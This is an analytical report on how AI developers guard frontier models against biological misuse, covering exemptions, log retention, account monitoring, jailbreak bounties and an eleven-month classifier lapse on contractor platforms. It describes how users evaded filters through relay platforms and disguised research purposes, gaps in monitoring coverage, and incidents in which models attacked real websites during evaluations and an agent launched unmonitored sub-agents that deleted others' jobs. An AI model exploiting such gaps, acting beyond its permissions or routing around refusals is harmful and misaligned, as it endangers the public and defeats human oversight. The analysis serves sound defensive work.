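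Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some customers can't accept this because they handle confidential data and have arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. For them, Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run the automated monitoring on records held in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, Anthropic lets eligible cybersecurity customers keep their no-storage arrangement, but it mentions no such allowance for life scientists. Anthropic expects biological weapons work to take weeks or months, so a reviewer with 30 days of data might see only the latest part of a long project, unless earlier warnings had led the company to keep more.

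A customer with an exemption must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse, unauthorized access or breach of the terms. OpenAI can then, at its sole discretion, demand more assurances, add conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund. In 2025, Anthropic reserved the milder option of switching its real-time guards back on for a customer that might be misusing the exemption or going beyond its scope. This is useful when the evidence is ambiguous, because the laboratory can continue most of its work while the company investigates.

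### The equivalent-assurance rule

The sixth criterion of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard allowed Anthropic to share a model with weaker safeguards only if it showed that other controls would "provide equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic suggested combining user vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan. It has since dropped this and the other criteria, but the sixth is still a good test for any exemption.

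Anthropic's estimates give a rough idea of what "equivalent" might mean. They imply that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 6 to 12 days of a 60-day project. An impostor with an exemption could use it on all 60 days. If vetting rejected nine in ten impostors and monitoring never caught the tenth, the average would be 6 days per impostor, which looks equivalent.

But the average is misleading, because nine of the impostors get nothing and the tenth gets two months of uninterrupted help, without the loss of quality that jailbreaks usually cause. A safer target would be to detect an approved impostor within 6 to 12 days, so that approval gains them little over a public jailbreak. Neither company has published how many applications it rejects or how quickly it notices misuse by an approved customer, so outsiders can't check either version of the claim.

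The assurance also depends on how the exemption fails.

#### A bad applicant is approved

Vetting is the main control on these exemptions, and it should work well against the novices Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards to stop. Someone with a science degree who plans to make a weapon rarely has the backing of a research institution, and it would be hard to fake one that passes a check of identity, affiliation and mission.

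Vetting is much weaker against a state programme. A government that wants a biological weapon can apply through a real institute with real scientists and a plausible mission. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, by McPhillips for CNN, describes five cases in which users got around Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some may have involved gain-of-function work. Nothing in the report suggests that these users had exemptions, but people willing to hide their purpose to get past a filter would presumably also do so when applying for an exemption.

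To detect an applicant who lies about their project, the developer has to rely on comparing their later use of the model with the project it approved. This works if the applicant's requests depart from the application, but it works badly if they chose a cover story that requires the same techniques as the weapon. That weakness matters more now that Anthropic's restrictions are aimed at well-funded groups as well as novices.

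#### An insider misuses access

A scientist at an honest institution may still be dishonest. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report discussed wrongly approved customers and stolen keys but did not treat this case separately. OpenAI's terms address it directly through access reviews, separation of duties, reporting channels and the named supervisor.

These controls rely on a scientist's colleagues, who are most likely to detect misuse because they know what the scientist is supposed to be working on and OpenAI doesn't. But the duty to report within 24 hours helps only once somebody suspects something, and an insider's questions may be hard to pick out by monitoring because they look like the rest of the laboratory's work. This supervision is valuable, but its quality depends on the institution. It is still more than Anthropic had for the contractors who used its models without the biological filters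 or such vetting.

Approving individuals as well as institutions is one way to improve these exemptions. The government version of OpenAI's access programme moves in this direction, with authorized users, narrowly defined projects and expert review of the scientific output.

#### A credential is stolen

Customers who connect through the API identify themselves with a secret key, and anyone who copies the key can use the exemption. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring customers to have good security, looking for leaked keys on criminal markets and watching for unusual use. Once it knows about a theft, it can cancel the key to end the thief's access immediately.

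Equivalent assurance is most plausible when a laboratory's key is stolen. The thief's questions are likely to differ from those of the laboratory's staff, and may come from a different place and at different hours. The laboratory also has strong reason to report the loss. The main risk is a thief who sends only a few requests a day among thousands of legitimate ones. Limiting each key to particular networks and to the approved subject would reduce what a thief could do with it.

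OpenAI's terms also require a customer to cover third-party claims if someone uses the customer's approved credentials in violation of the terms. This gives institutions a financial reason to guard their credentials, but it doesn't protect the public once a thief has got what they needed.

### Who gets left out

Large, established institutions can show that they are trustworthy much more easily than small or new ones. OpenAI's Special Access Program requires a service agreement, and applicants request the form through their account representative. A small laboratory that pays for ordinary subscriptions may have neither an agreement nor a representative. Anthropic's 2025 exemptions required an existing relationship and a history of compliance, which a new research group can't have.

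The insider controls are also harder for small groups. A university with a security office can separate duties and review access every few months, but in a four-person laboratory the person who oversees the programme may well be its heaviest user. The promise to cover third-party claims is another deterrent, since a large company can insure against that liability more easily than a small charity can. Government bodies are exempt from making this promise if the law forbids it.

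OpenAI counts supervised scientific education as a possible approved use, so a doctoral student could work under a university's exemption. An independent student, or one whose university hasn't applied, has to use the public model.

Politics adds to the difficulty for scientists in poorer countries. OpenAI has opened Rosalind Biodefense to qualified applicants worldwide but limits government access to the United States and selected allied partners. Anthropic blocks some regions entirely. Governments can also interrupt access to a model already in use, and a public-health laboratory that had built its outbreak response around the model would have no say. Anthropic's Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and after US approval the company restored it for a set of US organisations.

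People without an exemption can still use the public models and Anthropic's weaker fallback. The loss is greatest for a laboratory that is near an outbreak and has few ties to the institutions the companies know, because it may need detailed help quickly.

Both companies have made some effort to widen access. Rosalind Biodefense is free and invites academic groups, nonprofits and small companies. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and lets teams revise and resubmit them, though it says it receives too many to give detailed feedback on rejected proposals. Without that feedback, a first-time applicant may not know whether to fix the science or the security plan, though an experienced grants office can often guess what went wrong.

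Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 seats to scientists around the world for a year. Standard seats are free, and premium ones, with five times the usage limits, cost $15 a month. These prices make Claude easier to afford, but they don't help a virologist whose work is blocked by its filters.

One argument for keeping the programmes small is that each added user raises the chance of including someone who would misuse an exemption. If one vetted scientist in 100,000 would do so (an invented figure), a programme with 5,000 users would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such person, and a programme with 50,000 would have about a 39% chance. Wider access therefore needs better supervision of each user, or an exemption that unlocks less.

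Shared identity checks would make applying easier. One trusted body would confirm who a scientist is and where they work, and every developer would accept the result, so a small laboratory could prove its identity once instead of repeating the process for each company. But a mistake by that body or a stolen credential would expose several models at once. Developers would need to tell each other promptly when they withdrew someone's access, and scientists would need a way to challenge wrong decisions, since losing access to one model could mean losing access to all of them. Each developer would also still have to judge the scientist's project.

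A third party could make more of that judgment. A research funder, a national biosafety authority or a network of universities often knows local laboratories far better than an AI developer does, and could vouch for a group with no corporate contacts. It also wouldn't lose a sale by refusing an applicant, as a developer would. But it is difficult to decide which third parties to trust. Some countries have strong biosafety authorities and others have almost none, and a government with a secret weapons programme would vouch for its own institute.

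A narrower exemption is probably more practical for students and small laboratories. A group working on a mild virus could get troubleshooting help for that virus while the filters stayed on for everything else, with a larger institution supervising the account. The developer would need less assurance because mistakenly granting the exemption would give access to less. But it would need a classifier that could tell one virus from another in a long technical conversation. The August update to Fable 5 still filtered virology as a whole, which suggests that this is difficult.

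## Monitoring accounts and acting on misuse

A developer can learn very little about a user from an application form or a single blocked question. If it stores conversations, it can also look at what someone has asked over several weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI use such records to find people who have got past their filters, to close accounts and, in serious cases, to alert the authorities.

### From a flag to a decision

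Suppose someone asks for help with a dangerous virus and the classifier blocks the question. The user rewords it several times, and the sixth version gets an answer. Over the next two weeks, the same account asks about related laboratory work in a dozen separate conversations, any of which could belong to a vaccine project.

The developer stores these conversations, and an offline detector checks them later. Anthropic points out that such a detector can outperform the real-time guard because it doesn't face the same limits on delay and computing power. The guard has to keep up with all traffic while users wait, so the developer keeps it small. An offline detector can spend minutes on one conversation, process all of it before classifying it, and compare it with others. The developer can run the detector again on old conversations after learning of a new jailbreak.

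By the time the developer detects misuse, the user already has an answer. If the attacker needs 60 days of help and detection takes three, closing the account removes the remaining 57. Closing the account achieves little if one answer was enough, although the developer then knows which account received it.

The developer then groups the flags by account, because several flags on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. Real attempts are so rare that nearly all flags are false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a harmless user with 20 conversations has about a one in a million chance of collecting three flags. But a working virologist's flags are not independent, since the same subject can set off the detector every day. Grouping therefore works well for separating attackers from the general public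 but poorly for separating them from virologists.

A person has to read the conversations for that. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains who may read them for the company's most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags it, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. In the example, the reviewer would see five blocked attempts followed by a successful one, and would want to know whether the account belongs to someone with a laboratory and a reason for the work.

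The reviewer can warn the user or close the account. A warning gives an honest scientist a chance to explain, but it also teaches an attacker to be more careful. OpenAI says that it may suspend an account, investigate the user further and, "in egregious cases", notify law enforcement. It does not define "egregious", and unless the law requires a report, it decides whether to make one. That decision is easy when someone announces a plan to hurt people, but harder for the user in the example, because an impatient but honest researcher might have behaved in the same way. For that user, a suspension that can be appealed seems most defensible.

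Reviewers can give this much attention to only a few accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the second half of 2025. That is about 7,900 a day, so software almost certainly made most of the decisions. Investigators do look more closely at some groups of users. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber abuse over about a year, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

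### Who keeps the conversations

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, a developer keeps neither users' questions nor the model's answers. Companies in regulated industries often want this because rules restrict who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Automated filters can still check each exchange as it happens, but the developer can't go back over past conversations to look for patterns.

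On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models, which *Covered Models* lists as versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. The 30-day minimum storage period applies on every platform that offers them, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. After that period, software deletes the conversations unless a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Nothing changed for people with personal accounts, since Anthropic already stored their conversations.

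The list leaves out Opus 5.5, although Anthropic gave it the same expanded biology filters as Fable. A business with a zero-retention agreement can therefore still use Opus 5.5 without leaving a record to analyse.

Anthropic expected the new retention rule to be unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic called retention essential for catching "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic also warned that the rule put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules.

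OpenAI's reply of 19 August, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), instead promises to keep zero retention and previews a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's software will look for patterns across related conversations, which will stay on systems the customer controls or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI will learn the type and severity of the activity and can act against the account on that basis. Its staff will not see the conversation unless the customer shares it, for instance in an appeal. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September.

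Anthropic relaxed its rule for eligible customers after about three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents the scheme for customer-held records, which the company designed with more than 100 businesses. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for internal applications, though Anthropic may withdraw the permission if someone abuses it.

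| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who receives a warning | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable and Mythos by default | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Anthropic | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic: temporary zero retention on Fable | Not stored | Anthropic, from real-time safeguards only | Nobody at Anthropic |
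| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Systems or encrypted storage under the customer's control | The customer; OpenAI gets the type and severity | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer agrees |

Sending the warning to the customer works well if the culprit is a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. A bank, for example, wants to catch both, and it knows its own staff better than Anthropic does. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that they now have to staff the alert queue. Their teams are used to dealing with stolen credentials, but few will include someone who can assess a virology protocol.

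The arrangement works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the culprit. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which businesses are eligible. OpenAI's design handles the problem better because OpenAI itself receives a signal and can suspend the account. But the signal contains only a category and a severity, so a vaccine maker and an attacker could trigger the same one. OpenAI would then have to suspend both, ignore both, or ask the customer for the text, which an attacker could withhold or edit.

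### One project, many accounts

Storing conversations helps less if the developer can't tell which of them belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on operations the company had disrupted, describes several users who spread their work out. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles divided the work between sessions so that no single session revealed the whole aim. A procurement manager in Russia asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, and each request looked ordinary by itself.

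Anthropic also found the reverse problem, in which many people shared one account. A reseller used the account to pass on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If a detector treats such an account as one person, a single dangerous project could be a small part of a jumble of subjects. The developer has to sort the conversations by subject and style as well as by account, and will sort some of them wrongly.

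Theft also makes monitoring harder, because the thief's requests arrive under an honest customer's name. In one of the report's cybercrime cases, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. A thief who kept a laboratory's key that was exempt from filtering for that long would get more unfiltered access than the 6 to 12 days in 60 that Anthropic estimated in 2025 for public jailbreaks.

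When someone uses several companies' models for one project, each company sees only part of the evidence. Anthropic shares findings with other developers when it considers this appropriate, but it does so after an investigation, which requires one of the companies to have already become suspicious.

### Warnings from outside

Some warnings come from outside the company. In 2025 Anthropic ran a bug bounty that offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its CBRN filters, with larger rewards for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour.

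That rate applies only to people who succeed. If all 339 people who passed the first question in the public challenge had worked for 50 hours, and the four who passed all eight had each earned the top reward, the average pay would have been about $6 an hour. Most of the others probably gave up much sooner, so the true average would be higher. Even so, a rational tester would need another motive, such as curiosity or reputation. This matters because Anthropic's case relies on many people searching.

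Anthropic also hires threat-intelligence vendors to watch public forums and black markets for public universal jailbreaks, people selling jailbreaks, and leaked API keys, especially those of organisations with exemptions. Anthropic can simply cancel a leaked key, but if someone is selling a jailbreak, it first has to find out how the jailbreak works.

These sources can reveal what the developer's own logs miss, such as a jailbreak that nobody has used yet or one that circulates among customers whose data the company doesn't store. They are of little use against an attacker who finds a jailbreak and tells no one. Constantin reports that an unpaid outside tip in April 2026 exposed contractors who were misusing an API key, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. In February 2026, Anthropic still listed the bounty, the vendors and offline monitoring among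 its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

### From a warning to a fix

When a warning reveals a new jailbreak, the developer has to train its classifier to detect it. Anthropic tested a quick way to do this with about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues. It split the prompts into an earlier and a later half, used language models to write many variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and retrained the classifier on these variations.

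The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53% after the retraining, or from about 880 of the 8,000 prompts to about 42.

Dividing the prompts by date was sensible, because developers also have to stop future attacks using what they know about past ones. But both halves came from the same red-teaming effort, and many of the testers probably kept using similar methods, so the result gives little idea of how the classifier would do against a completely new method. Anthropic expects some attacks to get around this kind of defense entirely, and it allows weeks or months to develop a new defense when that happens.

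False alarms on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one more question in every 28. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse this increase by adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data. If that doesn't work, a company that patches its classifier every few weeks would block more and more ordinary science.

Training the new classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one or two hours, but putting it into production could take days. If a jailbreak appears on a forum on Monday, a vendor spots it on Wednesday, and the new classifier is ready that afternoon but doesn't go live until Saturday, attackers have had five days to use the jailbreak, and training took well under an hour of that time. Faster training would barely help, so the developer should concentrate on noticing jailbreaks sooner and deploying fixes more quickly.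 Some delay before deployment is still useful, because a classifier released in a hurry might block harmless requests across the whole service.

### The biological cases of September 2026

Anthropic's September report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Anthropic believed no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. None of them used Fable or Mythos.

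| What the user wanted help with | Claude models | What the filters did | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Not specified | Blocked the original request | Banned the accounts; acted against the relay networks; told authorities and other AI companies |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | Banned the account |
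| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Did not block it | Banned the account |
| A collection of venom molecules and software to optimize them, mainly for use as drugs | Not specified | Mostly did not intervene | Banned the account for evading regional limits |
| The redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Not specified | Mostly did not intervene | Banned the account for evading regional limits |

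The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The military connection worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

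Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developers regarded the scientists as customers who disliked being blocked, so they arranged for a competitor's model to answer questions Claude would refuse.

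Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed the authorities and the affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. In the weeks that followed, Claude helped edit documents from the chikungunya research, which emphasized the functions the modified virus had lost. Claude also wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, after the developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Meanwhile, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that store no data.

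This gives Anthropic a strong argument for retaining records, since their absence helped to hide what the platform's users were doing. It gives less reason to rely on bans, because closing accounts delayed the operator by only a few days, far less time than a biological research project takes. Sharing the findings may have achieved more, because other companies and governments could then act, but Anthropic doesn't report what they did.

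The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, when Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models had given mostly clerical help with analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have given much more. It counts this as a success for the filters, and they did limit uplift. But they also led the researcher to use models with weaker safeguards, where work on a potential pandemic virus continued for several weeks.

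In the third case, a customer of the reseller with more than a dozen users had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic noted that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defenses.

The classifier mostly didn't intervene in the last two cases because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas these users were trained scientists working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. One of them told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic concluded that filters can't settle such cases, because they can't identify a user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced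 biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

Much of the evidence against these users concerned who and where they were. Investigators noted links to a military institute, randomly generated email addresses, and logins that shared infrastructure with accounts Anthropic had already banned. In the last two cases, Anthropic said it banned the users for evading regional limits. That rule is much easier to apply than a judgement about dual-use science, but it would not have caught someone doing the same research under their own name in a permitted country. The five cases are therefore weak evidence of how well monitoring would find a lone novice.

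Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential, but McPhillips wrote that all of the roughly 35 involved potentially concerning activity.

Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists regularly evade its controls to do dual-use research, often knowing that it is dual-use. It said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. Other press accounts made a stronger claim that Anthropic did not make. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the models as "being used to develop biological weapons", and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*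 made the same claim about the researchers.

Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, gives the reactions of two biosecurity specialists who reviewed the report before publication. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models with this level of biological ability. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building pathogens.

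Weber's description implies an intention that Anthropic could not establish. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz about the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein's concern about gain-of-function work at a military institute is enough to justify closing an account, but not to accuse someone of building a weapon. Outsiders can't examine the evidence because Anthropic has withheld the details that would identify the scientists.

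The company also has an interest in how people read the report, since the cases support both its unpopular retention rule and its trusted-user programme. That is a reason to want someone else to check the cases, though it doesn't make them untrue. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* quotes a broader objection from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who said AI companies were in an uncomfortable position, making "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

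## Checking that safeguards run everywhere a model is used

Classifiers and account monitoring cover only the traffic that passes through them. A developer offers the same model in many places, and its engineers have to connect the safeguards in each one. For eleven months, Anthropic did not notice that it had failed to connect them on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

### One model, many configurations

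A deployment configuration is one way of making a model available. It consists of a product or interface, a group of users, and the safeguards and logging the developer has switched on for them. A student using the Claude app and a contractor rating Claude's answers may be talking to the same model, but their messages reach it through different software with different settings.

Some of this variation is deliberate. In an October 2024 plan, still published with its policy history, Anthropic (2026) said that the Claude app and the API would have its standard safeguards, while some partners, such as safety testers, might need adjusted ones. The company also listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" as a subject for further research.

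For each configuration, the developer has to check that the classifier runs, that its alerts and the conversations are recorded where they can be used, that only the right people have exemptions, and that users have been vetted as strictly as their access requires.

| Configuration | Classifier | Records | Exemptions and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Runs on every model that needs it | Alerts reach a reviewer | No ordinary account has an exemption |
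| API | Runs whatever options the customer sets | Alerts survive even if the customer stores nothing | Each exempt key belongs to an approved organisation |
| Partner cloud | Matches the developer's current version | The partner passes on alerts and keeps the required records | The developer can find out who the customer is |
| Fine-tuned model | Still works on the altered model | Include the training examples | Customizing a model brings no exemption with it |
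| Internal tools | Runs for staff and for the AI agents they start | Cover every employee and agent | Only staff who need an exemption have one |
| Contractor platform | Runs except during assigned red-teaming | Include alerts and transcripts | Vendors screen people strictly enough for their access |
| Evaluations | Off only in tests that require it | Cover the whole run | Access ends when the test does |

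On a partner cloud, another company operates part of the software between the customer and the model. Suppose the developer retrains its classifier to stop a new jailbreak and installs it on its own service on Saturday, but the partner doesn't install it until Wednesday. The jailbreak then works for four more days on the partner's cloud. Outsiders can't check for such delays, because Anthropic didn't release its documentation under the old third-party criterion.

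Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples, can weaken the model's refusals. It may also affect probes, which are classifiers that read the model's activations. A probe's weights fit the original model's activations, so the developer would have to test the probe again on each fine-tuned version.

Internal use is hard to monitor because much of it now comes from AI agents that employees set running. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic's offline monitors sample 25% of potentially consequential actions from the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. At that lower rate, an agent could make about 350 requests before there was an even chance that any had been sampled. These monitors look for misbehavior by the models, not for biology questions,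 but their coverage still differs more than a hundredfold between two routes to the models inside one company.

An agent can also remain exempt from safeguards while it browses the web, where an attacker could hide instructions in a page to try to make it do biological work for them. Anthropic considered it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a weapon this way. The same commentary found Anthropic's economic argument the most interesting. It holds that people would already be hijacking agents on a large scale to get free computing if they could, and no such operation seems to have succeeded. This is some evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence that an attacker couldn't get a few dozen answers from one exempt agent.

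Testers often switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do without them, so evaluations need their own checks. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had attacked real websites, using internet access that nobody had meant to give them. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic noticed the incidents only because events at OpenAI prompted the review. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. Without a complete list of evaluations, nobody can tell what share the review covered.

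### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it promised in its 2025 safeguards report to inventory its deployed models across different "surfaces", the products and interfaces through which people reach them. For each, it would assess whether it could still provide real-time classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response. It also promised to keep testing whether the safeguards performed consistently across surfaces, but it published no method or schedule for these tests.

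Before Anthropic released a model with significantly different capabilities, put an existing model on a new surface, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to consider how the change would affect the safeguards.

The officer's 30-day deadline for investigating and correcting a problem starts only when the company learns of it, so an unnoticed gap can last for a year without breaking the rule. Detecting gaps therefore depended on the inventory and the consistency tests, and their wording left room for an omission. An engineer could test every "product surface" and still miss a platform for paid raters, which might not count as a product because nobody buys access to it.

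Anthropic released several more capable models during the months of the lapse, and the review before each launch should have been another chance to catch it. But a reviewer who works from an incomplete list of surfaces will overlook the same surfaces with every new model.

### The lapse on the contractor platforms

AI companies pay people to compare and rate a model's answers and to try to provoke bad ones, then use the results in training. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation as one way Anthropic acquires data. Much of this work takes place on what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms.

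In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking biological classifiers had never run on these platforms. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. Constantin reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. That is around 400,000 exchanges a day, or 2,700 per person over the whole period. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, while the rest could only rate a fixed set of answers.

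The cause was a single setting that Anthropic had created for internal use. Any traffic that carried it skipped the blocking classifiers. The setting also turned off the logging of classifier alerts, so no alert from these platforms could reach a reviewer. The conversations were kept, but Anthropic could search them later only through the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic conceded that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", people with only a basic technical background. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. An attacker in that job could have asked dangerous questions without standing out, because red-teamers are paid to ask them.

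Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the gap only after publishing its first Risk Report in February. Anthropic disclosed the gap about four months after it closed. This timing alone does not establish whether the law required an earlier report.

### What the review found

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent on the platforms during the lapse and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and Anthropic then sorted them by origin.

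| Origin | Flagged transcripts | Transcripts staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

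The review is fairly good evidence against open, sustained misuse by an ordinary contractor. If Sonnet 5 caught only half of harmful conversations and its errors were independent, someone who held 20 such conversations would have had about a one in a million chance of escaping notice. Anthropic expects most weapons projects to need at least that much help.

The evidence is much weaker for someone working as a red-teamer, the route Anthropic itself had named. Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, or 8%. If one of the 378 had come from a real attacker, the sample would have had a 92% chance of missing it. If ten had, the chance of missing them all would still have been about 43%. A few people could have read the other 348 in a few days, and it is hard to see why Anthropic stopped at 30.

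A careful attacker might also have avoided being flagged. Sonnet 5 flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges, so its threshold was probably high. This kept the number of flagged transcripts small enough to read but would have let more borderline conversations through. If Sonnet 5 judged only what the contractors wrote, it could also have missed a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

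The argument from short conversations depends on Anthropic's assumption that attackers need sustained help. thezvi objects that an attacker may face only one bottleneck, which a single conversation could get them past. Short conversations can also add up, and the average contractor had 2,700 exchanges. Reading each contractor's transcripts in order would be a better test than measuring the length of conversations.

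### The revised rating

The gap was still open in February, when Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as very low. The company now says that the February report did not treat its human feedback platforms "as a risk surface", and that the rating should have been low rather than very low.

It was reasonable for Anthropic to lower its confidence even though it had found no harm, because a rating describes how likely harm was given the safeguards in place, and an important safeguard had been missing for 50,000 people. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the change matters, because thezvi found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium".

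The lapse's implications for safeguards elsewhere matter more than the new label. Anthropic wrote that it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thought this was the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without classifiers rather than used a jailbreak.

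The August report describes another failure of the same type, though it did not involve weapons. Anthropic uses filters to keep certain transcripts from its alignment research out of its training data. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that the filters were misconfigured and let the transcripts through for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

### The contractors who obtained a key

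Anthropic disclosed a separate incident involving its data-labelling vendors. A few contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models.

The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the company's core networks.

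Anthropic's ninety-minute response was fast, but if "several weeks" means three, the contractors had already had the key for about 500 hours when the response began. Their access ran through the vendors' environment, not the production API, so monitoring only the production API could not have detected it.

Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' activity and judged the risk to be low. thezvi agreed that they were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons. He was more worried that they might have been collecting the model's answers to train a copy, which might have the same dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

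The two incidents call for different remedies. The people with the key broke the rules, and better vetting or a more secure platform might have stopped them. The 50,000 contractors were using the platforms as Anthropic intended, so vetting them would not have fixed the problem, which was that the classifiers were off.

### Why monitoring missed the gap

Offline detectors, account reviews and investigations all rely on records, so they cannot find misuse in traffic that nobody logs. On the contractor platforms, the records of classifier alerts were missing, and an empty list of alerts looks the same whether nobody has misused the model or the classifier is off.

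*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a similar incident among the company's own staff. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks off, and these agents weren't monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, and Anthropic discovered the agents through the damage. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

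Colleagues notice deleted jobs within hours, but a misused biology answer would probably leave no such trace, because someone who has received help with a virus has every reason to keep quiet.

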